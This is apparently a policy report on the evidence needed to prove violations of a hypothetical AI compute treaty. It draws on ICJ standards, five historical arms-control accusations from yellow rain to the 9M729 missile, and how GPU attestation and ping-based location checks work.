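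The Court was less satisfied with how Britain had gathered its own evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, cut loose 22 mines and took two to Malta for examination. A French naval officer observed the sweep. Britain said it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that such a right of intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Yet it still relied on the sweep's evidence of the minefield. If commandos broke into a hidden data centre and photographed the racks, they would be acting unlawfully, but a court might still consider the photographs.

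In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. When Iran sued, the United States had to show that Iran was behind both incidents. Its evidence included satellite pictures of what it said were Iranian missile sites, and mines from the same area whose serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines. In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the ICJ found the evidence about the missile insufficient and called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It held by fourteen votes to two that the attacks could not be justified as necessary to protect essential American security interests.

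The serial numbers could show that a mine came from Iranian stocks, but the judges also wanted to know who had laid the one that hit the warship. Similarly, a GPU's signed reply can identify the chip without showing who is operating it.

The Court set out its strictest standard when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), evidence for charges of exceptional gravity must be "fully conclusive", both that the crime happened and that the accused state was responsible. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but it did not attribute the killings to Serbia.

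The judges gave most weight to evidence that others had already tested. They treated the trial findings of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal as "highly persuasive" because defence lawyers had been able to cross-examine the witnesses. They also gave considerable authority to a United Nations report on the fall of Srebrenica, citing its careful preparation, range of sources and independent authorship.

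The required proof therefore rises with the seriousness of the charge. Proving that a state misreported 200 chips would take less evidence than proving that it secretly built an AI system that could kill millions. But the ICJ may never hear such a case. It had jurisdiction over Bosnia's claim only through Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and both the United States and China opted out of that article when they joined. Even if an AI treaty had no court, third states could still use the ICJ's standards as a respectable reason for believing or doubting an accusation.

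### How AI researchers draw the distinction

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to contrasting evidence for export enforcement with evidence for a treaty. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed extra processor, installed with an AI chip, that would let others check claims about what the chip had done and could block computations that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie write that flexHEGs "need not be internationally trustworthy" for uses such as enforcing one country's export controls, though international trust would still help sell the chips. For long-term international use, they want an international body to approve the design and oversee the factories.

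Other researchers care more about who might attack the system. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, discusses confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data during processing and lets outsiders check what code ran. He thinks it is probably good enough to verify claims about commercial AI models, but that relying on it "might be foolhardy" if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Commercial buyers and treaty partners could therefore need different hardware even if they trusted the manufacturer equally.

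A third difference is whether the state being checked cooperates. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), separate unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, from cooperative ones, in which a state tries to show that it is complying. They think unilateral methods are of limited use for checking what computers are doing, because that is hard to see from outside. They define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. A system whose only members were the United States and China could meet this definition without convincing other states, such as Brazil.

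*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, calling for evidence that is "impossible to counterfeit" and that several parties can check independently, so that nobody has to trust another's claims. No real device meets the first condition, although one that would cost a billion dollars to forge might be good enough. The proposal also concerns evidence of compliance, which a government would supply willingly, whereas an accuser has to find evidence of a violation while the accused tries to hide it.

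### Does a treaty need stronger evidence?

The case for a gap between export enforcement and treaties can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. In export enforcement, the exporting government accuses, investigates and judges.
2. A sovereign state accused of breaking a treaty cannot be compelled to open its buildings or accept a verdict.
3. The response to a treaty violation depends on what other states believe.
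4. Other states discount evidence from a device that the accuser controls.
5. Therefore, evidence that is adequate for export enforcement may fail under a treaty.

The exporting government judges its own case when BIS puts a company on the Entity List, and the standard there, "specific and articulable facts," is much lower than the ICJ would want for a serious charge against a state. In a criminal trial, a jury decides, and its standard of reasonable doubt is close to the wording the ICJ used for inferences in the Corfu case. Many treaty accusations never face a formal standard, because a foreign minister can make one at a press conference. So the bar between states is higher than for an administrative sanction, but not obviously higher than for a conviction.

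Foreign companies are not much easier to compel than foreign states, because American warrants have no force abroad. BIS gets around this with the Unverified List and the Entity List, which it can use to restrict trade with companies that refuse to cooperate. Treaty members could do something similar. Baker and colleagues suggest that members might presume a violation if a state refused to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a violation.

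The parties would be wise to write into the treaty that refusing an inspection counts against a state, because the ICJ has been reluctant to draw that inference itself. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court said that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. But when Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the withholding. A government that closed a data centre to inspectors would probably also cite military secrecy, and its claim might be true.

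BIS also has more to threaten a company with. A Malaysian cloud company that loses access to Nvidia's chips may go out of business. China already can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so the United States would have to threaten it with something else.

### Acting without anyone's agreement

Powerful states don't always need other states to believe them. A president who has seen convincing intelligence can act on it without showing it to anyone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can allow states to suspend or end a treaty over another party's "material breach", but a state that relied on this would have to expect arguments about proof. Most arms control treaties offer an easier way out. A member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States left the Anti-Ballistic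 Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause without accusing Russia of a violation.

If the United States wanted only to free itself from a limit on training runs, private evidence would be enough. It would need to persuade other governments if it wanted them to impose sanctions, or to keep observing the treaty after the United States left. A state with fewer options would depend on persuasion much sooner. Brazil, for example, could do very little alone if it discovered a hidden American data centre.

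Export enforcement depends on foreign governments for more than permission to inspect. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charges were under Singapore's law, so prosecutors needed evidence that would satisfy a Singaporean judge. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and its officials have to decide for themselves whether a shipment breaks Malaysian rules.

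BIS already has to persuade these governments, which are in a sense third states. It helps that Malaysia and Singapore want to keep buying American chips, and that the suspects are usually companies, which a government can prosecute without accusing another government.

### Discounting the accuser's evidence

The strongest premise is that other states discount evidence from devices the accuser controls. To estimate roughly how large the discount can be, suppose again that the United States publishes 300 signed replies as evidence of a hidden Chinese data centre. Brazil initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the data centre exists. The United States would certainly have the replies if the data centre exists, and Brazil thinks there is a 20% chance that the Americans would forge them if it doesn't.

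In 20 out of 100 such situations, the data centre exists and Brazil sees genuine replies. In the other 80 it does not exist, and Brazil sees forged replies in 16 of them. Brazil therefore sees replies in 36 situations, and they are genuine in 20 of those, or 56%. If Brazil put the chance of forgery at 1% instead of 20%, it would be 96% sure that the data centre exists after seeing the same replies.

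Officials in Washington who know that nobody forged the replies have to worry only about honest mistakes. If they also started out 20% sure and put the chance of an honest mistake at one in a thousand, the same files the Brazilians have would make them 99.6% sure.

Collecting 30,000 replies instead of 300 would barely help, since someone with the root key could forge all of them. A longer key or a better signature formula would not help either. Brazil's confidence depends on whether the Americans could have forged the replies, which is an engineering question, and on whether they would have, which depends on their record. Roberts writes that many American allies had come to see the United States as "chronically unreliable" in confirming and sharing evidence of violations, after disputes such as the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" allegations about Soviet chemical and biological weapons.

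Evidence shown to an American jury could also be forged, but jurors would probably worry about this less, because lying under oath is a crime and jurors tend to trust their own country's courts more than foreign ministries trust each other.

Governments sometimes accept evidence from an interested party, particularly when they can compare it with their own. China would also find it harder to object to the root key if it had approved the arrangement when it signed the treaty. It could still accuse the Americans of abusing the key, but it would have to explain why it had accepted that risk.

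The conclusion holds, mainly because the audiences differ in how much they trust the accuser. Evidence that persuades other states can also fall short in a prosecution. If international inspectors found 3,000 undeclared chips, they might convince every government without helping an American prosecutor prove any particular person's intent.

### The accused can always deny it

A determined government can deny any evidence, so evidence is better judged by what third states would have to believe in order to accept the denial. If an American company holds the root key, third states need only believe that a few Americans cheated. If inspectors from twenty countries counted the chips with the accused state's own experts in the room, third states would have to believe in a conspiracy that included those experts.

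Denials are also more believable when innocent explanations are common. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could let chips "go missing" into a secret data centre and deny it, but only if chips often go missing anyway. Suppose a country has declared 960,000 chips and normally loses 1% of them each year to breakage, theft and bad paperwork. Inspectors would expect 9,600 chips to go missing, so the government could hide several thousand without attracting attention. If better records cut the normal loss to 0.01%, inspectors would expect 96 to go missing, and a loss of 5,000 would be very hard to explain.

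Routine record-keeping years before an accusation helps make the accusation more persuasive, because it removes the innocent explanations that a violator would otherwise use.

### Persuaded states may still do nothing

Iklé thought debates about arms control paid too much attention to detection. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the likely consequences outweigh the gains. In the 1961 article he warned that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget, and he thought the injured country itself might prefer to protect its other policies rather than respond.

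Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured state to where it would have been without the treaty, which he said looks to a cheater like "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, but the injured state has to pay for them and risk a more intense arms race.

The problem may be worse for AI. If China trained a powerful model in a hidden data centre, the United States could respond by lifting its own limits on training, but China would keep the model and the months of work it had gained. A stronger response, such as a joint embargo on chipmaking equipment, would need the Netherlands, Japan and others to take part.

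Forty years later, Roberts replied that the world had changed in ways Iklé did not foresee. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures. Several treaties had their own bodies for handling violations, and the Security Council had become a court of last resort. Roberts noted that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator with North Korea, credited sanctions with helping to change that government's decisions. But Roberts conceded that few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

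He also doubted that evidence was always the real obstacle. He suggested that some allies must find it more convenient to argue with the United States about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, because the violations did not threaten them, and better evidence would not have changed that.

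A hidden AI project might worry more governments than a distant nuclear programme, if they thought losing control of a powerful system would endanger everyone. Governments that saw AI mainly as an economic contest might care only whether their own companies would lose business. Persuasive evidence probably matters most to governments that are willing to act but face opposition at home. A Dutch minister who wanted to stop sales of chipmaking machines to China would have to defend the decision to parliament and to ASML, and an inspectors' report would make that much easier than an American assurance would.

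## Past accusations of treaty violations and why they did or did not persuade

No state has yet accused another of breaking an AI treaty, because none exists. The closest precedents are disputes over biological, nuclear and missile agreements. In each of the five below, the United States made the accusation or supplied part of the evidence. The accusations against North Korea in 1993 and Russia in 2014 were almost certainly right. The one against Iraq in 2003 was wrong, and two earlier ones against the Soviet Union were very probably wrong too.

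### Yellow rain, from 1981

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with fungal poisons for use against resistance fighters. This would have violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Hmong refugees, from a highland people who had fought for the CIA, described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left sticky spots. Two American reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks.

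The physical evidence consisted of spotted leaves, yellow powder, blood and urine. One laboratory at the University of Minnesota ran nearly all the tests behind the accusation, looking for trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce. It reported them in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. The highest reading, 143 parts per million of a toxin called T-2, came from yellow material that an aircraft had allegedly sprayed in Laos.

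Refugees and soldiers had collected most of the samples and handed them to relief workers or officials. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, points out that without a record of who had handled the samples, nobody could rule out substitution or contamination. Most refugees who gave blood also did so weeks after the alleged attacks. US Army researchers later injected monkeys with T-2 and concluded that blood tests for its main breakdown product were useful only for the first six hours.

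Several governments could check because they had their own samples or received American ones. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes in any. British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The American and British laboratories tested portions of the 143-parts-per-million sample with equipment that should have detected a few parts per million, and found none.

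Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, suspect that the Minnesota laboratory contaminated its samples, because it had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years. Their suspicion is supported by a 1987 report from a US military intelligence centre, which lists positive results for 24 of 146 people in the control group, who should have tested negative.

Defenders of the accusation argued that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker cites a US Navy experiment in which trichothecenes disappeared from leaf surfaces within a week. But the Minnesota laboratory received its most toxic sample seven months after the alleged attack, so rapid decay would make that result harder to believe.

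American officials proposed that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs, and one analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same blend. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, recognized the spots from a description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he went to Thailand with Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and a Thai bee specialist. They watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had explained an almost identical scare in Jiangsu province the same way in a 1977 journal article, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

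Canada, Britain and France publicly endorsed the American accusation. Britain did so in December 1982, eleven months after a British scientist had seen the pollen. Australia expressed doubts, and most other governments that investigated said nothing. Laos and Vietnam refused entry to a United Nations expert group. The group reported that the allegations had not been proven, but that it could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

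Starting in 1983, a team from the US State and Defense Departments interviewed refugees again, more carefully. One man who had earlier said he saw attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. In 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding, and researchers learned of it only through freedom of information requests. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the administration was still repeating the charge in 1987. The government has never withdrawn it.

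Meselson was defending his own explanation, and Tucker is more open to the possibility that someone used an unidentified chemical. But nobody recovered a contaminated munition, and Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues noted in 1985 that doctors had not authenticated any victims. The Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at the time with a huge secret programme, but Meselson and Robinson know of no evidence that the programme included trichothecenes.

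### Soviet nuclear test yields, 1976 to 1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments observed it from 1976, although neither had ratified it. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. It measured P waves, the first to arrive, at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude. Then it converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula:

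magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + a correction for the test site

The constants A and B came mostly from explosions of known size in Nevada. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. American scientists had known of this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

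In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring office began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The next year its scientific reviewers agreed that its yield estimates needed correcting. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the reviewers chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

Even after half a correction, a legal test could look like a serious violation. At a site that inflated yields by a factor of 3.75, as the Alaskan one did, a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 560 kilotons. Because magnitude is a logarithm, analysts who subtracted only half of the difference in magnitude would still overestimate the yield by the square root of 3.75, or 1.9, and put it at about 290 kilotons. Kazakhstan had its own inflation factor, but the same arithmetic applies.

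The United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty in measurements of Soviet tests, which they put at a factor of two. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. This was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more, so the Soviets could not have counted on measurement error to hide a violation.

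The Air Force ran the monitoring network outside the Soviet Union, and the U.S. government kept A and B secret. Only the Soviet Union knew the true size of its tests. The treaty required both sides to exchange data on calibration tests once they ratified it, but some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately. Partly for that reason, the two sides did not exchange the data until 1988.

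Outsiders could still check much of the accusation, because anyone with a good seismometer could record seismic waves from the tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that analysts who ignored geology had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Other seismologists calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1982 were nearly the same size and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect of a country testing right up to the limit.

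President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. The speed of the crushing gives an estimate of the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each hosted a nuclear test that the other measured with its own instruments.

According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Distant Soviet seismometers measured 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and they were probably right. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 was consistent with a yield of 140. Soviet tests that had measured slightly over 150 kilotons deserved the same allowance.

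The data exchange also gave each side explosions of known size at the other's test site, which it could use to correct its formula. The US government refused to release the Soviet figures, so outside scientists had to wait until a Soviet journal published a list of yields in 1989. Measurements from a seismic station in Norway agreed with four of those yields to within about 30%.

In 1990 the US government softened its accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, and in September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. Van der Vink and Paine, who think opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the technical doubts to delay one, had a stake in the debate, since Paine worked for an organisation that campaigned for a ban. Relations between Washington and Moscow had also improved greatly by 1990, so the better measurements may not have been the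 main reason for the vote.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, much less than the several kilograms a bomb requires. It said it had done so in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor.

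IAEA inspectors wiped dust from the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. The dust's americium content showed when the plutonium had been purified. Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Of every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, about 5 turn into americium in the first year, 9 by the end of the second and 14 by the end of the third. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, as it claimed, all the dust should have been about two years old. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

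A second test compared isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the higher the proportion of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so the separated plutonium and the waste from the same rods should contain the same proportion. North Korea's samples had different proportions. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There should have been more plutonium and more waste somewhere, but Blix said that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

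The inspectors took these samples themselves, and the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed them. North Korea could examine the results, and it replied at length. It argued that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought the North Korean account could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

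The best further check was to look for the missing waste. Separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. American satellite photographs showed a likely waste site at Yongbyon that somebody had covered with earth and planted with trees. They also showed a two-storey building whose lower storey was now hidden by earth. IAEA officials had visited that building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, and had noticed nothing odd. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, calling both sites military.

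In February 1993 Blix's staff showed the photographs to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, in closed session. The photographs came from a government hostile to North Korea, but they were consistent with a discrepancy the IAEA had found from its own samples. The Board called for access without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, with China and Libya voting against. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board could support this second finding without knowing how much plutonium was missing.

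These findings did not lead North Korea to grant access. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States tried to draft a sanctions resolution that China and Japan would accept, then dropped the effort when former President Jimmy Carter negotiated a freeze. The IAEA reported in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (December 2002) that it had been unable to implement its safeguards fully since 1993. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

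### Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq was hiding such weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described what informants had said. One claim, about mobile germ laboratories, depended largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany whom the CIA had not been able to question. Powell also argued that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs.

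American officials and foreign intelligence services held nearly all of this evidence. Other members of the Council could look at the photographs and listen to the recordings, but they could not question the sources or find out what Powell had omitted. But inspectors in Iraq, unlike the IAEA in Yongbyon, could visit the disputed sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, reported in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* on 7 March that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

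Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but their specifications seemed surprisingly strict for that purpose. IAEA inspectors read design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the engineers. They learned that Iraqis had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed them as the project struggled. The IAEA concluded that the tubes probably had nothing to do with centrifuges. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that President Bush had twice claimed the opposite in major speeches.

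The United States and Britain also made an allegation about uranium from Niger, which Powell had left out of his presentation. Their evidence included documents that appeared to show an agreement between Niger and Iraq. The IAEA compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, consulted outside experts, and concluded that the documents were "not authentic".

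The accusers did not contest the IAEA's conclusion. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a secret memo written four days after ElBaradei spoke, accepted it. The memo noted that a foreign government had supplied the documents, and that the United States had warned the IAEA of its doubts about them when it handed them over in February. The public case against Iraq had not included those doubts.

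Britain and Spain supported the United States, but most of the Council did not, and on 17 March the three governments gave up seeking a resolution to authorise force. The invasion began three days later. American investigators who searched Iraq afterwards concluded that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspectors' evidence was better than Powell's and probably helped other governments to withhold their support, but it did not stop the United States, which was willing to act alone.

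### The Russian 9M729 missile, 2014 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban, but did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, for more than three years.

Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the evidence on 30 November 2018. Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test might have been legal on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

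The inference is sound only if both tests used the same missile, and the United States did not publish the data that would let outsiders judge whether they did. It relied on its own sensors, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Allies with capable intelligence services could investigate independently. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that its own services had confirmed the missile's existence. Smaller allies had to rely largely on confidential briefings.

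In the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* of 4 December 2018, the ministers wrote that allies "have concluded" that the missile violated the treaty. They strongly supported the American finding but did not describe any measurements or name the governments that had made their own. Breaking Defense reported that all 29 NATO members agreed. The same day, the United States gave Russia sixty days to comply. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, allies led by Germany had pressed for one more attempt at diplomacy. Some may therefore have endorsed the finding partly to gain time for the treaty.

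Governments outside the alliance were less committed. On 21 December Russia asked the United Nations General Assembly to support a resolution on preserving the treaty. The Assembly rejected it by 46 votes to 43, and 78 states abstained. The vote suggests that many of these governments did not want to take sides, although it did not address whether the missile violated the treaty.

Russia had acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. In January 2019 the Russian army showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, but the visitors could not verify the range by looking at the canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

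Stronger public evidence came only in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, in one case over more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is hardly neutral, but others can examine a missile's wreckage and compare its launch area with where it landed.

### Comparing the five cases

The table applies the seven properties of persuasive evidence to the most important evidence in each dispute.

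| Property | Yellow rain samples | Soviet seismic data | North Korean swipe samples | Niger documents | 9M729 intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Doubtful; refugees supplied them | Yes | Yes; inspectors took them | No; forged | Outsiders could not tell |
| Unaltered | Unknown; no record of handling | Yes; many stations recorded the waves | No sign of tampering | Irrelevant once known to be forged | Outsiders could not tell |
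| Complete | No; most control results unpublished | No; Soviet yields missing until 1988 | No; two sites closed | No; American doubts kept from the public | No; flight data secret |
| Repeatable | Yes, but other laboratories found no toxin | Yes, with a good seismometer | Partly; no new samples from the disputed sites | Yes, with genuine letters to compare | Only by states with their own intelligence |
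| Independent of the accuser | No | Partly; outside seismologists had their own data | Yes | No, but the IAEA tested them | Mostly no |
| Transferable | Partly; governments could share samples | Yes, apart from the secret formula | Partly; details were confidential | Yes, once handed over | No |
| Open to reply | Only in part; some evidence was secret | Yes, especially after 1988 | Yes | Yes; the IAEA consulted Iraq and Niger | Only in part; Russia did not get the full data |

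These properties are poor predictors of which governments believed an accusation. NATO's members endorsed the accusation that outsiders were least able to check, and China voted against the finding on North Korea even though it had some of the best evidence. Alliances explain much of this, but not all of it. Australia doubted yellow rain, and Japan resisted sanctions on North Korea even though North Korea was a much greater threat to Japan than to the United States.

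Five disputes are too few to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of politics. They are also a biased sample, because they are famous. A violator that confessed privately when shown good evidence would have attracted less attention, and nobody can study violations that remain secret. The fact that three of these five accusations were false therefore does not show that most accusations are false.

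The cases are more useful as evidence that a government can sincerely rely on a contaminated laboratory, a formula derived from the wrong kind of rock or a forged letter. In the earlier example of the hidden data centre, officials in Washington were 99.6% sure because they put the chance of an honest mistake at one in a thousand. If the real chance is one in twenty, they should be only 83% sure. An accusing government therefore has reason to want outside checks even if it does not care what other states think.

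The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that many countries lack the resources to monitor a treaty themselves and rely on the organisations that carry it out. In the cases where outsiders made progress, they had something known to compare with the disputed evidence: fresh bee droppings, an explosion of announced size, genuine letters from Niger. In the 9M729 dispute, they had nothing comparable until the missile was used in war. For ping-based location verification, the equivalent would be replies from chips whose positions both governments already know, so that each could see how long a signal really takes to travel through the network.

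## What a chip's output proves and what it leaves open

An American official and a Chinese official could visit a data centre in Singapore together and agree that a particular GPU is there. Replies from that chip would show both governments how the network behaves. The governments could then compare those replies with a fast reply that a server in Hong Kong receives from a chip neither of them can visit. How much the Hong Kong reply proves depends on its signature and its delay, which establish different things.

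### A signed reply, step by step

An attestation involves roughly five steps.

1. The checker picks a random number, called the challenge. It is usually 256 bits long, so the chance of guessing it in advance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.
2. The chip signs the challenge together with hashes of its software and settings, which engineers call measurements. It returns them with its certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular chip or company.
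3. The checker tests the signature with the chip's public key and confirms that the reply contains the right challenge.
4. The checker follows the certificates upward. One of the maker's intermediate keys signed the chip's certificate, and the root key signed the certificate of the intermediate key. The checker must already have the root's public key from a trusted source, or a forger could supply a whole chain of their own.
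5. The checker looks up whether the maker has withdrawn any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with the values the maker expects from genuine software.

A valid reply shows that a holder of the chip's key answered the challenge after the checker picked it. It shows that the chip itself answered only if the maker put the key in that chip and nowhere else, and nobody has copied it since. The measurements depend on the same conditions, because someone with a copy of the key could sign any measurements.

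The signature does not show where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation requires trust in the company's hierarchy of keys and does not address a machine's physical location. An H100 would sign the same way in Kuala Lumpur as in Shenzhen. The signature also does not identify the chip's owner or user. If a thousand chips reply, the checker learns that there are at least a thousand keys, but learns nothing about chips that did not reply.

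### How a delay limits distance

Ping-based location verification also times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways in that time, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The limit of 1,500 kilometres for a ten-millisecond reply assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, discusses both speeds. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so the responder could be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, an accuser who expects a hostile audience should use 1,500 kilometres.

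Signing also takes time. If the chip spends four of the ten milliseconds on the signature, the signal was travelling for only six, and the chip is within 900 kilometres. But the server's operator can't safely subtract those four milliseconds without being sure that nobody could produce the signature faster.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, because congestion, detours and a busy chip can only slow a reply, and no signal travels faster than light. A decoy beside the server could pass the challenge to a distant chip, but waiting for the answer would delay its reply. To fake a nearby location, a cheat would have to bring the chip's key near the server or falsify the server's clock or position. One fast reply is therefore better evidence of location than many slow ones, so an operator should ping a chip many times and keep the shortest delay.

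A ping shows only that a chip is within a certain distance of a known point. The six-millisecond reply from the missing Malaysian chip put it within 900 kilometres of Hong Kong. That area includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but also Taipei and Hanoi, so the reply does not show that the chip is in China. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

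This can be a serious problem near borders. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland, which is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A server in Gdańsk would need a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in Kaliningrad.

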